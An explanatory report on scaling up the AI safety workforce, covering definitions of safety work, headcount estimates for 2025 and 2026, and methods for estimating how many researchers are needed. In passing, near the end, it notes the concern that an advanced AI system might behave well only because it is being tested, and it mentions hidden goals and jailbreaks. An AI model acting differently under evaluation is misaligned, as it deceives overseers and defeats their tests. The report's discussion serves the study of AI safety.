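# Mobilising research talent toward AI safety: how many people, where they would come from, and what past mobilisations show

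## What does it mean to mobilise talent toward AI safety?

AI safety is the effort to prevent or reduce the harm that artificial intelligence systems can do. Mobilising talent toward it means a deliberate, fast and large increase in the number of people who do that work. Calls for such a mobilisation have grown louder in 2026, and they usually compare the field with frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Much of these companies' effort goes into capabilities work, which is research and engineering meant to make AI systems more powerful or more commercially useful.

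AI safety work includes technical research and governance. Technical AI safety research is research and engineering meant to make AI systems behave as intended, test them for dangerous behaviour, or limit the harm they can do. AI governance work is research, policy, regulation, auditing and advocacy on how companies, governments and others develop and use AI.

*Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) traces the field's quick early growth to the 2014 publication of *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on machines far more capable than people. *Timeline of AI safety* records that in 2016 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) made AI safety a focus area, the paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" appeared, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI opened. Still, only a few dozen people worked full time on the risks of advanced AI in 2017, according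 to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the career advice charity 80,000 Hours. By 2025 there were over a thousand. The discussion beneath *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* cites a similar rise in output, from fewer than 20 papers and forum posts in 2017 to over 400 in 2022. 80,000 Hours attributes some of the growth to public interest in AI and much of it to deliberate recruiting and training, but it is not a neutral judge, because it recommends such recruiting as a career.

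### The jobs

A safety researcher designs experiments on open questions, such as how people can supervise a model that knows more than they do. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) describes a proposed method called debate. A model answers a question and defends its answer against challenges from another system, often a copy of itself, while a person who could not have checked the answer alone decides which side won. A researcher might spend a year testing whether that person is right more often with the debate than without it.

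Safety engineers build the tools. For example, an engineer at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, might write software that sends a new model requests for dangerous chemical recipes and records how often it complies. The two jobs overlap, and plenty of people do both.

Governance staff work on rules and the institutions that enforce them. A policy officer at Encode, an advocacy group that pushes for state AI laws, might draft amendments to a bill and brief legislators before the vote. California already requires the largest AI companies to report publicly on how they manage risks such as cyberattacks and bioweapons. Governance work includes writing such laws and reading the resulting reports. Governments are short of people who can do it. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, published by the AI policy think tank IAPS, finds that the US federal government's capable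 teams are often small and overextended, and that most of the relevant expertise is outside government.

### What counts as safety work

AI safety has no settled boundaries. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would count any research project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, including work on biased algorithms, privacy and misinformation. They observe that many people in the field in practice use the term more narrowly, for work on catastrophic risks from future systems. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) maps a network of over 6,000 papers and finds that the safety and ethics literatures are largely separate, with fragile links between them. Including ethics researchers makes a headcount of the field larger.

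The line between safety and capabilities work is harder to draw, and it matters more for a mobilisation. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard example. People compare a model's answers and mark the better ones. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the first model to produce answers that the second one scores highly. This works because people can recognise a good answer more easily than they can write one. RLHF steers a model away from insults and dangerous advice, but it also makes the model more helpful and so easier to sell. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes it as standard on current models and commercially valuable regardless of any concern about catastrophe.

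Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of RLHF, debated with a critic whether the people who developed it had made AI safer or mostly brought dangerous AI closer. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, the critic argued that RLHF was nearly the only difference between ChatGPT and the model before it, and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and drawn something like $10 billion into AI. Christiano replied that other training methods would have worked about as well, and that the public would soon have noticed how good the models had become even without ChatGPT. He guessed that withholding ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks, while the critic guessed closer to eight to sixteen. Both guesses concern ChatGPT as a whole, and RLHF was only one part of it.

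Ren, Basart and colleagues tried to replace this kind of argument with measurement in *Safetywashing* (2024). They gave dozens of language models a single capabilities score each, based on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and checked how closely safety benchmarks correlated with that score. Two benchmarks of how well a model satisfies human preferences, which is what RLHF trains for, had correlations of 79% and 62%. Ordinary capabilities benchmarks correlate with one another at about 68% on average, so these "alignment" tests were measuring much the same thing as capabilities benchmarks. Ren and colleagues would therefore reserve the word "safety" for research goals that are measurably distinct from general capability.

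One definition classifies work by its aim and the other by its effect. RLHF meets the first and, judging by those benchmarks, does badly on the second, so whether an engineer who improves it counts as a safety worker or a capabilities worker depends on the definition used. The benchmark test uses models from 2024 or earlier, and it cannot assess governance work or anything else that produces no benchmark score.

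### Recruitment, redirection and reassignment

Recruitment brings students, academics, career changers and other newcomers into the field. Calum Best, for example, moved from global health to AI safety after two years of hesitation, according to Rodriguez in *It's still up to us in 2027*, an appeal from the 80,000 Hours podcast for listeners to change jobs. Many recruits enter through fellowships, which are paid, fixed-term programmes where newcomers do a project under an experienced mentor.

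Redirection moves people who already have relevant skills out of other work, especially capabilities work. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, asked for this on 8 October 2026. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), he tells the researchers he trained that independent safety organisations lack time and people like them. Some cases fall between recruitment and redirection. Top mathematicians, for example, have rare skills but would have a good deal to learn. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports an initial grant of $10 million to help the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that will encourage them to work on AI safety.

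Reassignment is the redirection of staff by their current employer, as when a frontier developer moves fifty engineers from a product team to testing AI models for dangerous behaviour.

These routes differ in their switching costs and in how much they take away from capabilities work. The switching cost is the money, time and productivity lost in changing research field. It is likely to be high for a biologist who has never trained a model and low for an engineer who moves to a safety team at the same company. Replaceability is the extent to which an employer makes up for a departure by hiring someone else. If an engineer leaves a frontier developer for a safety institute and the company fills the post within a month, safety work gains a person with almost no loss to capabilities work. A company that reassigns its own engineers can leave their old posts empty, but it does not have to.

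*Industrializing a small field*, an August 2026 essay that takes the Manhattan Project as its model, criticises funders of AI safety for waiting for applications. It proposes that funders instead work out which skills the field needs, find the researchers closest to the problem and ask what it would take for those researchers to change subject, preferably with their whole research group.

### Stock, flow and useful work

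People discussing the size of the field often mix up quantities that behave differently. One of these is the stock, the number of people working at a given moment, such as the figure of over a thousand in 2025. The best unit for it is the full-time equivalent (FTE), which counts two half-time staff as one.

The flow is the number of people who enter the field in a year. 80,000 Hours reports an estimate from Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that train and host people in the field, that programmes will train around 2,000 AI safety research fellows in 2026 and only about 300 fellows in other kinds of work. These fellows would roughly triple the stock of a thousand or so people only if they all found posts after their fellowships ended.

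Even the number of people already in the field depends on who counts them. According to 80,000 Hours, the training organisation BlueDot Impact has taught more than 7,000 people, nearly 1,000 of whom now hold full-time AI safety roles. The field has probably grown since the 2025 count, and the two figures probably rest on different definitions of an AI safety role. Otherwise, BlueDot's former students would make up most of the field.

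The amount of useful work need not rise in proportion to the number of people. Rodriguez reports a calculation by Claire Zabel of Coefficient Giving: someone who needs three months to learn the field, find a role and get up to speed has nine useful months left in the first year, and each further month of delay removes more than a tenth of that time. 80,000 Hours describes talent as heavy-tailed, meaning that the best performers produce far more than their colleagues, so a few exceptional recruits may add more than a hundred average ones. Newcomers also take up senior researchers' time. A field's absorptive capacity is the number of newcomers it can supervise and employ productively in a given period. Beyond that number, extra recruits can lower output for a while, because senior researchers stop doing research to train them.

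### The case for mobilising

The AI safety field is small relative to its goals. In its foreword to *The Launch Sequence*, a collection of proposed projects, the Washington think tank IFP estimates that around 2% of published AI papers are technical research on misuse and misalignment. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient Giving's staff say they expect about $1 billion in AI grants from their main funding partner in 2026 and need more people to give it away, which suggests that money is no longer the obvious obstacle.

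AI progress is also fast. When OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, its leaders spoke openly of the arrival of artificial general intelligence, which the company defines as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes an Anthropic employee saying that the company does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (getting AI far more capable than humans to act as its developers intend) and is not clearly on track to find one. If people like him are right, safety research may come too late unless the field grows faster than it would on its own.

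The remaining argument is economic. A company that pays for a better way to detect deception in AI models, and publishes it, bears the whole cost while its rivals and the public share the benefit. Economists call this kind of research a public good, and markets tend to undersupply public goods. IFP grants that leading developers have some incentive to prevent misuse of their models, but warns that in the worst case this incentive could be tiny compared with the risk they impose on everyone else. The argument is weaker for work like RLHF, which companies pay for because it improves the product. It is strongest for safety work that nobody can sell, so a mobilisation that mainly added people to commercially useful work would do little to fix the undersupply.

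Many people who argue for moving talent into AI safety also recruit, train or fund people in the field. That is a reason to examine doubts about their argument carefully, though it doesn't mean they are wrong.

### The main doubts

More people may not speed up AI safety research. 80,000 Hours, which wants the field to grow, describes it as having many early-career people and few experienced managers. The effect of adding people also depends largely on which kind of task is holding the research back. Some tasks are easy to divide, and twice as many engineers can probably test twice as many models for dangers. But a thousand people may not find a way to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors any sooner than five hundred would.

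People hired for "safety" may end up advancing capabilities. *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* makes this argument about jobs at frontier developers. It argues that tools for inspecting and aligning models help turn them into products, and that findings about dangerous capabilities give colleagues ideas for building new ones. Bengio takes a milder view. He accepts that staff inside the companies have information and resources that outsiders lack, but he thinks their safety efforts are not doing enough to slow the race. The RLHF dispute is an example of the same doubt, though a person can accept that the effect exists and still think it small, as the one-to-four-week guess shows. The worry applies less to an engineer at an independent testing body.

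Slowing AI development may also matter more than adding people. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, says that developers should probably slow down now. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) explains that if development runs twice as fast, each generation of AI systems stays current for half as long, so researchers have half the time to study it and use it in their work. By that reasoning, doubling the number of researchers would only offset a doubling of speed, and only if the newcomers were as productive as existing researchers. Slowing down would need people too. "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of July 2026 reported in Fortune (2026), says that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to pace AI development deliberately, and asks the US government to support an international effort to build them.

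## How many people work on AI safety and governance now?

About 1,100 full-time equivalents (FTEs) worked in AI safety and governance in September 2025, according to the most detailed published count, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025). McAleese estimated that about 600 FTEs did technical AI safety work and about 500 did non-technical work such as policy, governance, advocacy and forecasting. His estimate for 2022 was 300 technical and 100 non-technical FTEs. No full count for 2026 seems to exist, and a May 2026 review of the field's hiring needs listed a reliable headcount among the things that still need to be published.

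The true number for 2025 was probably higher than 1,100, and may have been close to twice that.

### Counting organisation by organisation

McAleese listed every AI safety organisation he could find, with its founding year. He looked at each one's team page, LinkedIn and published research, then guessed how many FTEs it had, a step he calls intuitive. To estimate past totals, he assumed that each organisation had always had its present number of staff, added up the organisations that existed in each year from 2010 to 2025, and fitted a curve to the totals. An exponential curve fitted best for technical work, with FTEs growing 21% a year and organisations 24%.

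McAleese's totals are inconsistent. The post's text gives 629 technical FTEs at 70 organisations, while the bottom row of its table gives 645. The table's 69 rows add up to 629, so the 645 is probably left over from an earlier version, which listed Apart Research twice, with 10 FTEs and with 40, until a commenter noticed and McAleese removed the duplicate. Three of the groups closed in 2024, and without their 25 FTEs the active total is 604. For non-technical work, the text gives 500 FTEs at 49 organisations, but the table lists only 45, with 489 FTEs. These differences don't change the rounded figures.

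The guesses about large organisations affect the total more, because most groups on the technical list are tiny and just fifteen account for about 60% of the active FTEs. McAleese gives Anthropic 40 technical safety FTEs, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15. Google DeepMind's figure is one lower than that of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do. When a commenter expressed surprise, McAleese explained that he had worked partly from the companies' research agendas and publications. He accepted that he might be missing people, especially staff who work on safety only some of the time. Another commenter thought that Google DeepMind's safety team already had more than 40 people.

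Some smaller entries are too low and others too high. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI estimated that it had about 18 technical FTEs, compared with McAleese's figure of 10. The non-technical list gives 25 FTEs for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but a commenter from the centre thought that perhaps a quarter of its work concerned the risks of advanced AI.

The count also leaves out whole groups of people. A university researcher who divides the week between safety and ordinary language-model research is not counted unless their group is on the list. In 2024, McAleese wrote that he suspected safety work in universities had grown faster than the new organisations, and that the true number could therefore be much higher than his model's estimate.

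McAleese's technical list also has only one group in China, at Peking University, with 10 FTEs. Yet the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026) estimates that 41% of the researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference, work in China, against 34% in the United States. Researchers in China may well do less safety work, but it is hard to believe that they do so little.

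One commenter estimated the size of the undercount from McAleese's own revisions. His 2025 post gave higher figures for every past year than his 2022 post had, as if he kept finding people who had already been in the field for years. If this pattern held, the commenter argued, the true 2025 figure would be 50 to 100% higher, or roughly 900 to 1,200 technical safety FTEs. McAleese agreed that a longer list of organisations explained part of the revision. The rest came from a change of method. In 2022 he had assumed that organisations start with one person and grow steadily, but in 2025 he counted their full staff from the first day, which raises the figures for past years even if no new people are found. The commenter's correction is therefore probably too large, though the 2025 figure still seems too low.

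### Inside the frontier developers

Frontier developers do not publish how many safety staff they have. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, a Bloomberg Opinion column of 18 March, Olson (2026) describes asking them for the number without success. She then turned to Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, which searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public pages for people doing safety work at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. According to the version of the column in Mint, the firm found 373 people, out of more than 11,000 employees at the four companies. That is at most 3.4% of their staff.

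Glass.ai used a generous definition that covered people who keep AI tools aligned with human values, keep them secure, or stop them from harming users' mental health. It considered staff with uninformative titles such as "member of technical staff", safety fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws. Many bug bounty participants are presumably outsiders, so the 373 may include people who are not among the 11,000 employees.

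OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic objected that the estimates were too low but declined to supply better ones. xAI did not reply. Anthropic said that safety was part of all its key teams' work, and that the 119 safety staff attributed to it "materially understates" how many people there work mainly on reducing risks from advanced AI. The objection has some merit, since an engineer who builds monitoring tools inside a product team may never mention safety on LinkedIn. But the companies have the payroll data and an interest in looking careful, so their objections deserve limited weight without figures to support them.

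A later attempt to get the numbers did little better. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on their safety practices, the Future of Life Institute asked companies to describe their technical safety research teams and give the approximate FTEs in each, counting every person once. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams but gave no figures. Only the Chinese company Z.ai gave a number, "10+", and it described the team's work as immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards). Many safety researchers would not count this kind of work.

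Published research can't replace staffing data. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, and used a language model to judge from each title whether the work was about safety. The safety share rose at OpenAI and fell steadily at Anthropic. Commenters pointed out that Finke's program had missed a separate Anthropic site where many of its alignment posts appear. They also objected that companies publish much of their safety work but keep most research on improving their best models secret, so even complete publication data would not show how researchers divide their time.

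### Forty or 119?

McAleese's count of 40 technical safety FTEs at Anthropic and Glass.ai's count of 119 safety staff are only six months apart. Growth cannot explain the gap, since even doubling would have brought the team to only 80. Most of the difference must come from what each counted. McAleese looked for teams working full time on technical safety research or interpretability, which is the study of what happens inside a model. Glass.ai also included security, user protection and people on short contracts, so someone who blocks fraudulent uses of Claude could be in its count but not in McAleese's.

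The way staff at three or four companies are counted can change the total for the whole field by about a quarter. McAleese's two lists together give OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic 105 FTEs. Replacing those with Glass.ai's 373 people, who include xAI's staff, raises the field from about 1,100 to about 1,370. The higher total mixes two definitions, so it is not a proper estimate.

An earlier estimate had the same difficulty. In *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, written for 80,000 Hours, Hilton (2023) estimated 400 FTEs, with a 90% interval from 200 to 1,000. He counted only work aimed directly at existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster, and excluded people still in training. For technical safety, he used the geometric mean of three estimates, which comes to about 310 FTEs: a mean of 196 from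 a database of organisations, 267 from McAleese's 2022 data, and 580 from a method that estimated the relevant share of academic computer science. The highest estimate was about three times the lowest and came from the method that included the most university research.

Hilton also estimated that around 800 more people worked in complementary roles, such as support staff at the same organisations. Including them would have tripled his total, but his interval for that group ran from 2 to 2,357, so the estimate is close to a guess.

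### Small compared with what?

The largest comparison group comes from *Identifying the AI Development Workforce* (June 2026), by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The report estimates that the United States had about 519,000 AI development workers in March 2026, and counts 331,445 job postings in 2025. CSET defines these workers as people who design, train, fine-tune, scale and deploy AI systems. Its count is much smaller than earlier ones because it excludes people who only use AI in other jobs. CSET trained a classifier to identify AI development jobs in postings, and used a dataset of employee profiles to estimate how many people hold them.

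That is about 860 AI developers in one country for each of McAleese's 604 technical safety FTEs worldwide. The ratio is a poor guide to the balance between safety and capabilities work, because CSET's definition includes people who do nothing to bring more powerful AI closer, such as someone who fine-tunes a model to sort insurance claims.

Research talent is a closer comparison. The Carnegie study counts 25,677 authors on the papers that NeurIPS accepted for 2025, and 604 is 2.4% of that. The comparison is rough because some of those authors are safety researchers, many are probably students, and plenty of capable people publish elsewhere or not at all. Still, the result is close to the 2% of AI papers that IFP attributes to technical research on misuse and misalignment.

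Total staff at the frontier developers is an imperfect denominator because it includes many people who do no research. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, classified the companies' open roles in early March. Sales and related work made up 31% of the openings at Anthropic and 28% at OpenAI, while research made up only 12% and 7%. They warn that postings show whom a company wants to hire, and that one posting can lead to ten hires or none. Even so, the 3.4% from Glass.ai probably understates how many safety workers there are for each capabilities researcher inside these companies. We cannot tell by how much without the staffing data that the companies withhold.

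The technical safety workforce is about 0.1% the size of the group of AI developers and 2.4% the size of the group of people who publish AI research. The choice of group changes the percentage more than any error in McAleese's list does. The second group is more useful for thinking about a mobilisation, because people who publish AI research are much more likely to be able to do safety research than the average AI developer.

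### Is safety keeping up?

McAleese's 21% growth rate may be too low because his model seems to overcount researchers in earlier years. It assumes that Google DeepMind has had 30 safety researchers every year since its founding in 2010. A commenter who remembered the field in 2015 thought that at most 30 people in the world did this kind of work then. The model's estimate for that year is about 50, which McAleese agreed was too high.

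Under his assumption, the organisations in his table that existed by 2022 had 386 technical FTEs that year, compared with the 300 he estimated at the time. Growth to 604 in three years is 16% a year from 386 and 26% from 300. The lower rate understates growth, but the higher one overstates it because the 2025 list is longer and some of the organisations added were already at work in 2022. About 20% a year is a fair estimate.

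The non-technical figures are much less reliable. A rise from 100 to 500 would mean growth of 71% a year, but nearly 300 of the 489 FTEs in the 2025 table are at organisations that already existed in 2022. Some of these, including the Ada Lovelace Institute and AI Now, were not on McAleese's 2022 list. He gives the growth rate as roughly 30%, but also finds that a straight line fits the data well, which would mean that the field adds the same number of people each year and its percentage growth rate falls. He also notes that the number of researchers listing "AI governance" as an interest on Google Scholar rose from 45 to over 300 between his two posts, though some of them will have been doing the same work in 2022 and calling it something else.

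Capabilities work has probably grown faster than technical safety. One of McAleese's commenters estimated its growth at 30 to 40% a year, because OpenAI had gone from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 and the number of machine learning papers was doubling roughly every two years. The Information reported an earlier burst of hiring, when Anthropic went from 85 to 300 staff within a year and OpenAI from 375 to 770. Company headcount exaggerates the trend because much recent hiring is in sales. The growth in papers, about 41% a year, is better evidence, though it also includes safety papers.

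If the number of capabilities workers grows at 30 to 40% a year and the number of technical safety workers at 21%, the ratio of safety to capabilities workers will halve in about five to ten years. A mobilisation would have to raise safety growth to 30 to 40% a year just to keep the ratio constant.

An organisation's safety staff can also shrink while the organisation grows. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported a claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, that nearly half of the company's staff working on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left within several months. This is one former employee's estimate, and some of those who left presumably continued safety work elsewhere. But McAleese's method would miss such a loss, because his model assumes that an organisation has the same number of staff every year.

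If the 2025 growth rates have continued, McAleese's lists would total about 1,400 FTEs in autumn 2026. His commenter's correction would raise that to between 2,100 and 2,800 if applied to the whole field, which is further than the commenter took it. The lower half of that range, around 2,000 people, seems a reasonable working figure. It leaves out most of the year's fellows, who would add perhaps 500 FTEs if 2,000 of them each spent three months on a project.

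| Estimate | Date | Scope | Method | Result | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese, first count | 2022 | Technical and non-technical work, worldwide | Guessed staffing for each listed organisation | 300 + 100 FTEs | Too low: the list was short |
| Hilton | January 2023 | Direct work on existential risk, worldwide | Geometric mean of three estimates | 400 FTEs (200 to 1,000) | Too low for the wider field: leaves out support staff and indirect work |
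| McAleese, second count | September 2025 | Technical and non-technical work, worldwide | As in 2022, with a longer list | 604 + about 500 FTEs | Too low, especially for companies, universities and China |
| Glass.ai, in Mint | March 2026 | Safety staff at four companies, broadly defined | Search of LinkedIn and other public pages | 373 people | Too low according to the companies; too high as a count of researchers |
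| Carnegie Endowment | 2025 conference | Authors of accepted NeurIPS papers | Conference records | 25,677 people | Too low for AI research as a whole; includes safety researchers |
| CSET | March 2026 | AI development workers, United States only | Job classifier and employee profiles | About 519,000 people | Far too high as a count of people advancing frontier AI |

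## How many people would be needed?

Nobody seems to have published a target headcount for AI safety backed by a calculation. The closest is *How hard a problem is alignment*, a March 2026 essay that guesses the field is 10 to 20% of the way through its work and proposes more than doubling its growth rate, but doesn't give a final size.

There are at least four ways to estimate the number: from a share of the industry's effort, a list of tasks, the size of comparable projects, or how much research extra people would produce. For technical work, most of the results below fall between about 1,500 and 6,000 FTEs, compared with McAleese's count of about 600 in 2025. Under pessimistic assumptions about the value of extra researchers, the number is so much higher that hiring is no longer a sensible way to get more research.

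### A share of the industry's effort

The best-known proposal is in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a consensus paper by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) that the journal Science published in May 2024. It calls on major technology companies and public funders to put at least a third of their AI research and development (R&D) budgets into safety and ethical use. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI together have about 11,000 employees. A third of that is about 3,700 people, about ten times the 373 safety staff Glass.ai found at those companies.

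The assumption that a third of the R&D budget would employ a third of the staff is shaky. An R&D budget doesn't pay for sales staff or lawyers, so if only half of the 11,000 do research and engineering, a third of them is about 1,800. Computing costs could push the figure back up. If a company spent three quarters of its capabilities budget on computing power and a quarter on salaries, while its safety teams split their money evenly between the two, a third of the R&D budget would employ half of the research staff.

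Bengio and colleagues describe a third as comparable to what companies and funders spend on AI capabilities, but give no calculation for that figure. A fixed share is easy to state and monitor, and it ensures that safety work grows with the company. Its weakness is that the amount of safety work needed depends on the AI systems, not the payroll. If the four companies hired 3,000 more salespeople, this method would require 1,000 more safety staff.

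OpenAI chose a lower share in 2023, when it promised 20% of its computing power over four years to the problem of aligning superintelligence. The promise covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by then, so the share fell as the total grew. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), the economist Li Gan cites both proposals and uses a model of risk to try to work out where extra computing power for safety should come from. In Gan's baseline scenario, a developer gives 5% of its computing power to safety research and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. In the model, moving computing power from customers to safety research, with more of it early on, lowers the chance to 51%. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%.

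Gan acknowledges that these percentages follow from a scenario built on risk judgments, and they concern computers rather than people. Still, they show that properly defending a share requires an estimate of how much each additional unit of safety work reduces the danger, which nobody has measured for researchers.

### A list of tasks

Counting tasks avoids the dependence on company size. This means listing the jobs that need doing, estimating how many people each one takes, and adding up the numbers.

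Bengio and colleagues name nine research challenges, including overseeing systems that can produce false but convincing answers, keeping behaviour reliable in new situations, understanding what happens inside a model, and testing for dangerous capabilities. Outside evaluation would also need staff. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, proposes that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether the company follows its own safety practices.

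The size of existing organisations is the best available guide to how many staff each task needs. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists 31 technical FTEs at METR, 50 at the UK AI Security Institute, and an average of nine across the active organisations on its technical list. The table uses rounded figures from this analysis. The number of units in each row and the size of the security teams are guesses.

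| Task | Units | FTEs per unit | Total FTEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | 10 developers | 30 | 300 |
| Government testing | 5 national institutes | 50 | 250 |
| Open research challenges | 9 challenges, 10 teams each | 10 | 900 |
| Securing models against theft and sabotage | 10 developers | 30 | 300 |
| Total | | | 1,750 |

The estimate allows ten teams for each challenge because the challenges are broad. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, an annual catalogue of the field's research, divides testing into several lines of work. Its website lists 13 papers on whether models can carry out long tasks by themselves, 11 on whether they understand their own situation, and six on their knowledge of biological and chemical weapons. Someone who is good at one of these may not be much help with another. The total would be 1,300 with five teams per challenge and 2,650 with twenty.

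The security row could be much too low. The five organisations that McAleese classes as AI security have 21 FTEs between them, and defending a developer against a hostile state might easily take a hundred people rather than thirty. That change alone would bring the total to 2,450.

A more basic problem is that staff numbers at existing groups may understate how many people the work needs. METR has about 30 people partly because that is how many it could find, pay and manage, and its workload might justify three times as many. Finishing the tasks on the list also would not make AI safe. Bengio and colleagues point out that tests can show that a model has a dangerous capability but cannot reliably show that it lacks one. So the task count is best read as a minimum for work that people already know how to do, and it leaves out governance staff.

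### Other large projects

A comment on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* compares the field with large scientific and technical projects. It lists about 2,000 researchers for the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine and about 3,000 for the Human Genome Project, which sequenced human DNA between 1990 and 2003. It also lists about 2,000 engineers and scientists for ITER, an experimental fusion reactor, and about 3,000 researchers on site at CERN, the particle physics laboratory. These figures are rough because they came from ChatGPT with web search. The comment concludes that a few thousand talented and focused people can make progress on a major technical problem.

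The same comment shows how easily a comparison goes wrong. It puts the Apollo programme at about 400,000 FTEs and the discovery of the law of gravitation at one (Isaac Newton). Apollo's total includes people who made rocket parts and ran launch sites, and AI safety has no equivalent of that work. The vaccine project had another 3,000 people in manufacturing and logistics, ITER has about 5,000 people in total, and CERN has some 15,000 outside collaborators. A project's headcount can be two to five times as large depending on who counts as staff. Another commenter compared AI safety with climate change, using a government count of "green jobs", and someone objected that those are not research jobs.

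The large projects suggest a figure of 2,000 to 3,000 people if only researchers and engineers are counted. But these projects were chosen because they seemed comparable, and most of them are famous because they succeeded. ITER is an exception, since it began in 2006, has thousands of staff and is still unfinished. The Human Genome Project also had a clear end point and a task that some twenty centres could share, whereas safety researchers do not agree on what a solution would look like. They may also get fewer chances to learn from failure than rocket engineers did.

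One reply to the comment accepted that a few thousand people might be enough but argued that having too few would be much worse than having too many. The argument is right if the extra people do no harm, but weaker if they take up senior researchers' time or end up improving AI capabilities.

Headcounts also leave out how long the work lasts, so 3,000 people working for three years look the same as 3,000 working for thirteen. *How hard a problem is alignment* compares person-years instead, and judges AI safety harder than the steam engine but probably easier than Apollo. Its guess that the field is 10 to 20% done allows a rough estimate of the total work required. A technical workforce that reached 600 in 2025 after growing 21% a year had done about 3,100 person-years of work. If that is 10 to 20% of the job, the whole job takes between 16,000 and 31,000 person-years.

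At 21% growth, the field would finish in eight to twelve years and have 3,000 to 6,000 technical staff by the end. At 42% growth, it would finish in six to eight years and have 5,000 to 10,500. These estimates depend on a guess about how much of the work is already done. They also depend on the assumption that ten people working for one year achieve as much as one person working for ten years, which is often false.

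### Does ten times the staff produce ten times the research?

Economists who study research usually assume that output grows as N to the power λ, where N is the number of researchers and λ (lambda) measures how strongly output responds to adding more of them at once. If λ is 1, ten times the people produce ten times the output. At 0.5 they produce 3.2 times as much, and at 0.2 only 1.6 times. A value below 1 is normal, because people duplicate one another's work and later recruits may be less productive than the first.

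The standard equation comes from the economist Charles Jones. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write it as

(1/A)(dA/dt) = θA^(−β) I^λ

The left side is the growth rate of A, the level of technology. I is the research input, such as the number of scientists, and θ is a constant. β describes how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. This effect is separate from researchers getting in each other's way.

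Most published estimates of λ are low. *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) combined the results of many studies and found an average of about 0.2. At that value, doubling the number of researchers adds only 15% to output. The average was higher in studies that measured research input by labour, which is the relevant case here. The paper also found some evidence of publication bias. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists earlier estimates ranging from 0.10 to 0.85, most of them below 0.5.

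Erdil and colleagues give good reasons to distrust any precise value of λ. When they fitted the equation to US productivity from 1948 to 2014, their best estimate was 1.33, with a standard error of about 0.8. Because the number of researchers and productivity rose together for decades, with a correlation of 0.974, the 67 years of data contain about as much information on λ as three independent observations. Erdil and colleagues could not rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that extra researchers made no difference.

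It is unclear how much of this applies to AI safety. Several of the older studies measured output by patents, and many covered whole economies with huge numbers of researchers. In a field of several hundred people, whole topics have only a handful of specialists, so duplication should be less of a problem. But a small field also has fewer experienced people to direct newcomers. A λ of about 0.5 seems a reasonable working assumption, though 0.3 or 0.8 would not be surprising.

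The headcount depends heavily on the choice of λ. Tripling the technical research that 600 people produce would take about 2,400 people if λ were 0.8, 5,400 if it were 0.5, and about 146,000 at the average value that Sequeira and Neves found. No plausible mobilisation could supply 146,000 people, so anyone who believed that figure should look for another way to make AI safer.

### Work that divides and work that doesn't

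A single λ for the whole field hides big differences between kinds of work. Testing, auditing companies, finding security flaws, and replicating experiments are easy to divide among many people, so their λ is probably close to 1, at least until every important model has a team.

Some research on the inside of models can be split among many small groups, each taking one problem. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) describes an approach that applies simple existing tools to specific problems, such as detecting a hidden goal, without first working out everything a model does. A complete account of how a model works may first need a better method, and adding people who use the present method would not necessarily produce one.

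The hardest problems to divide among researchers are those where nobody yet knows what would work. Bengio and colleagues warn that an advanced system might behave well only because it is being tested. Running ten times as many tests of the same type would not solve that. Bengio and colleagues also say that some challenges may need breakthroughs, and that we do not know whether technical work can solve them in time.

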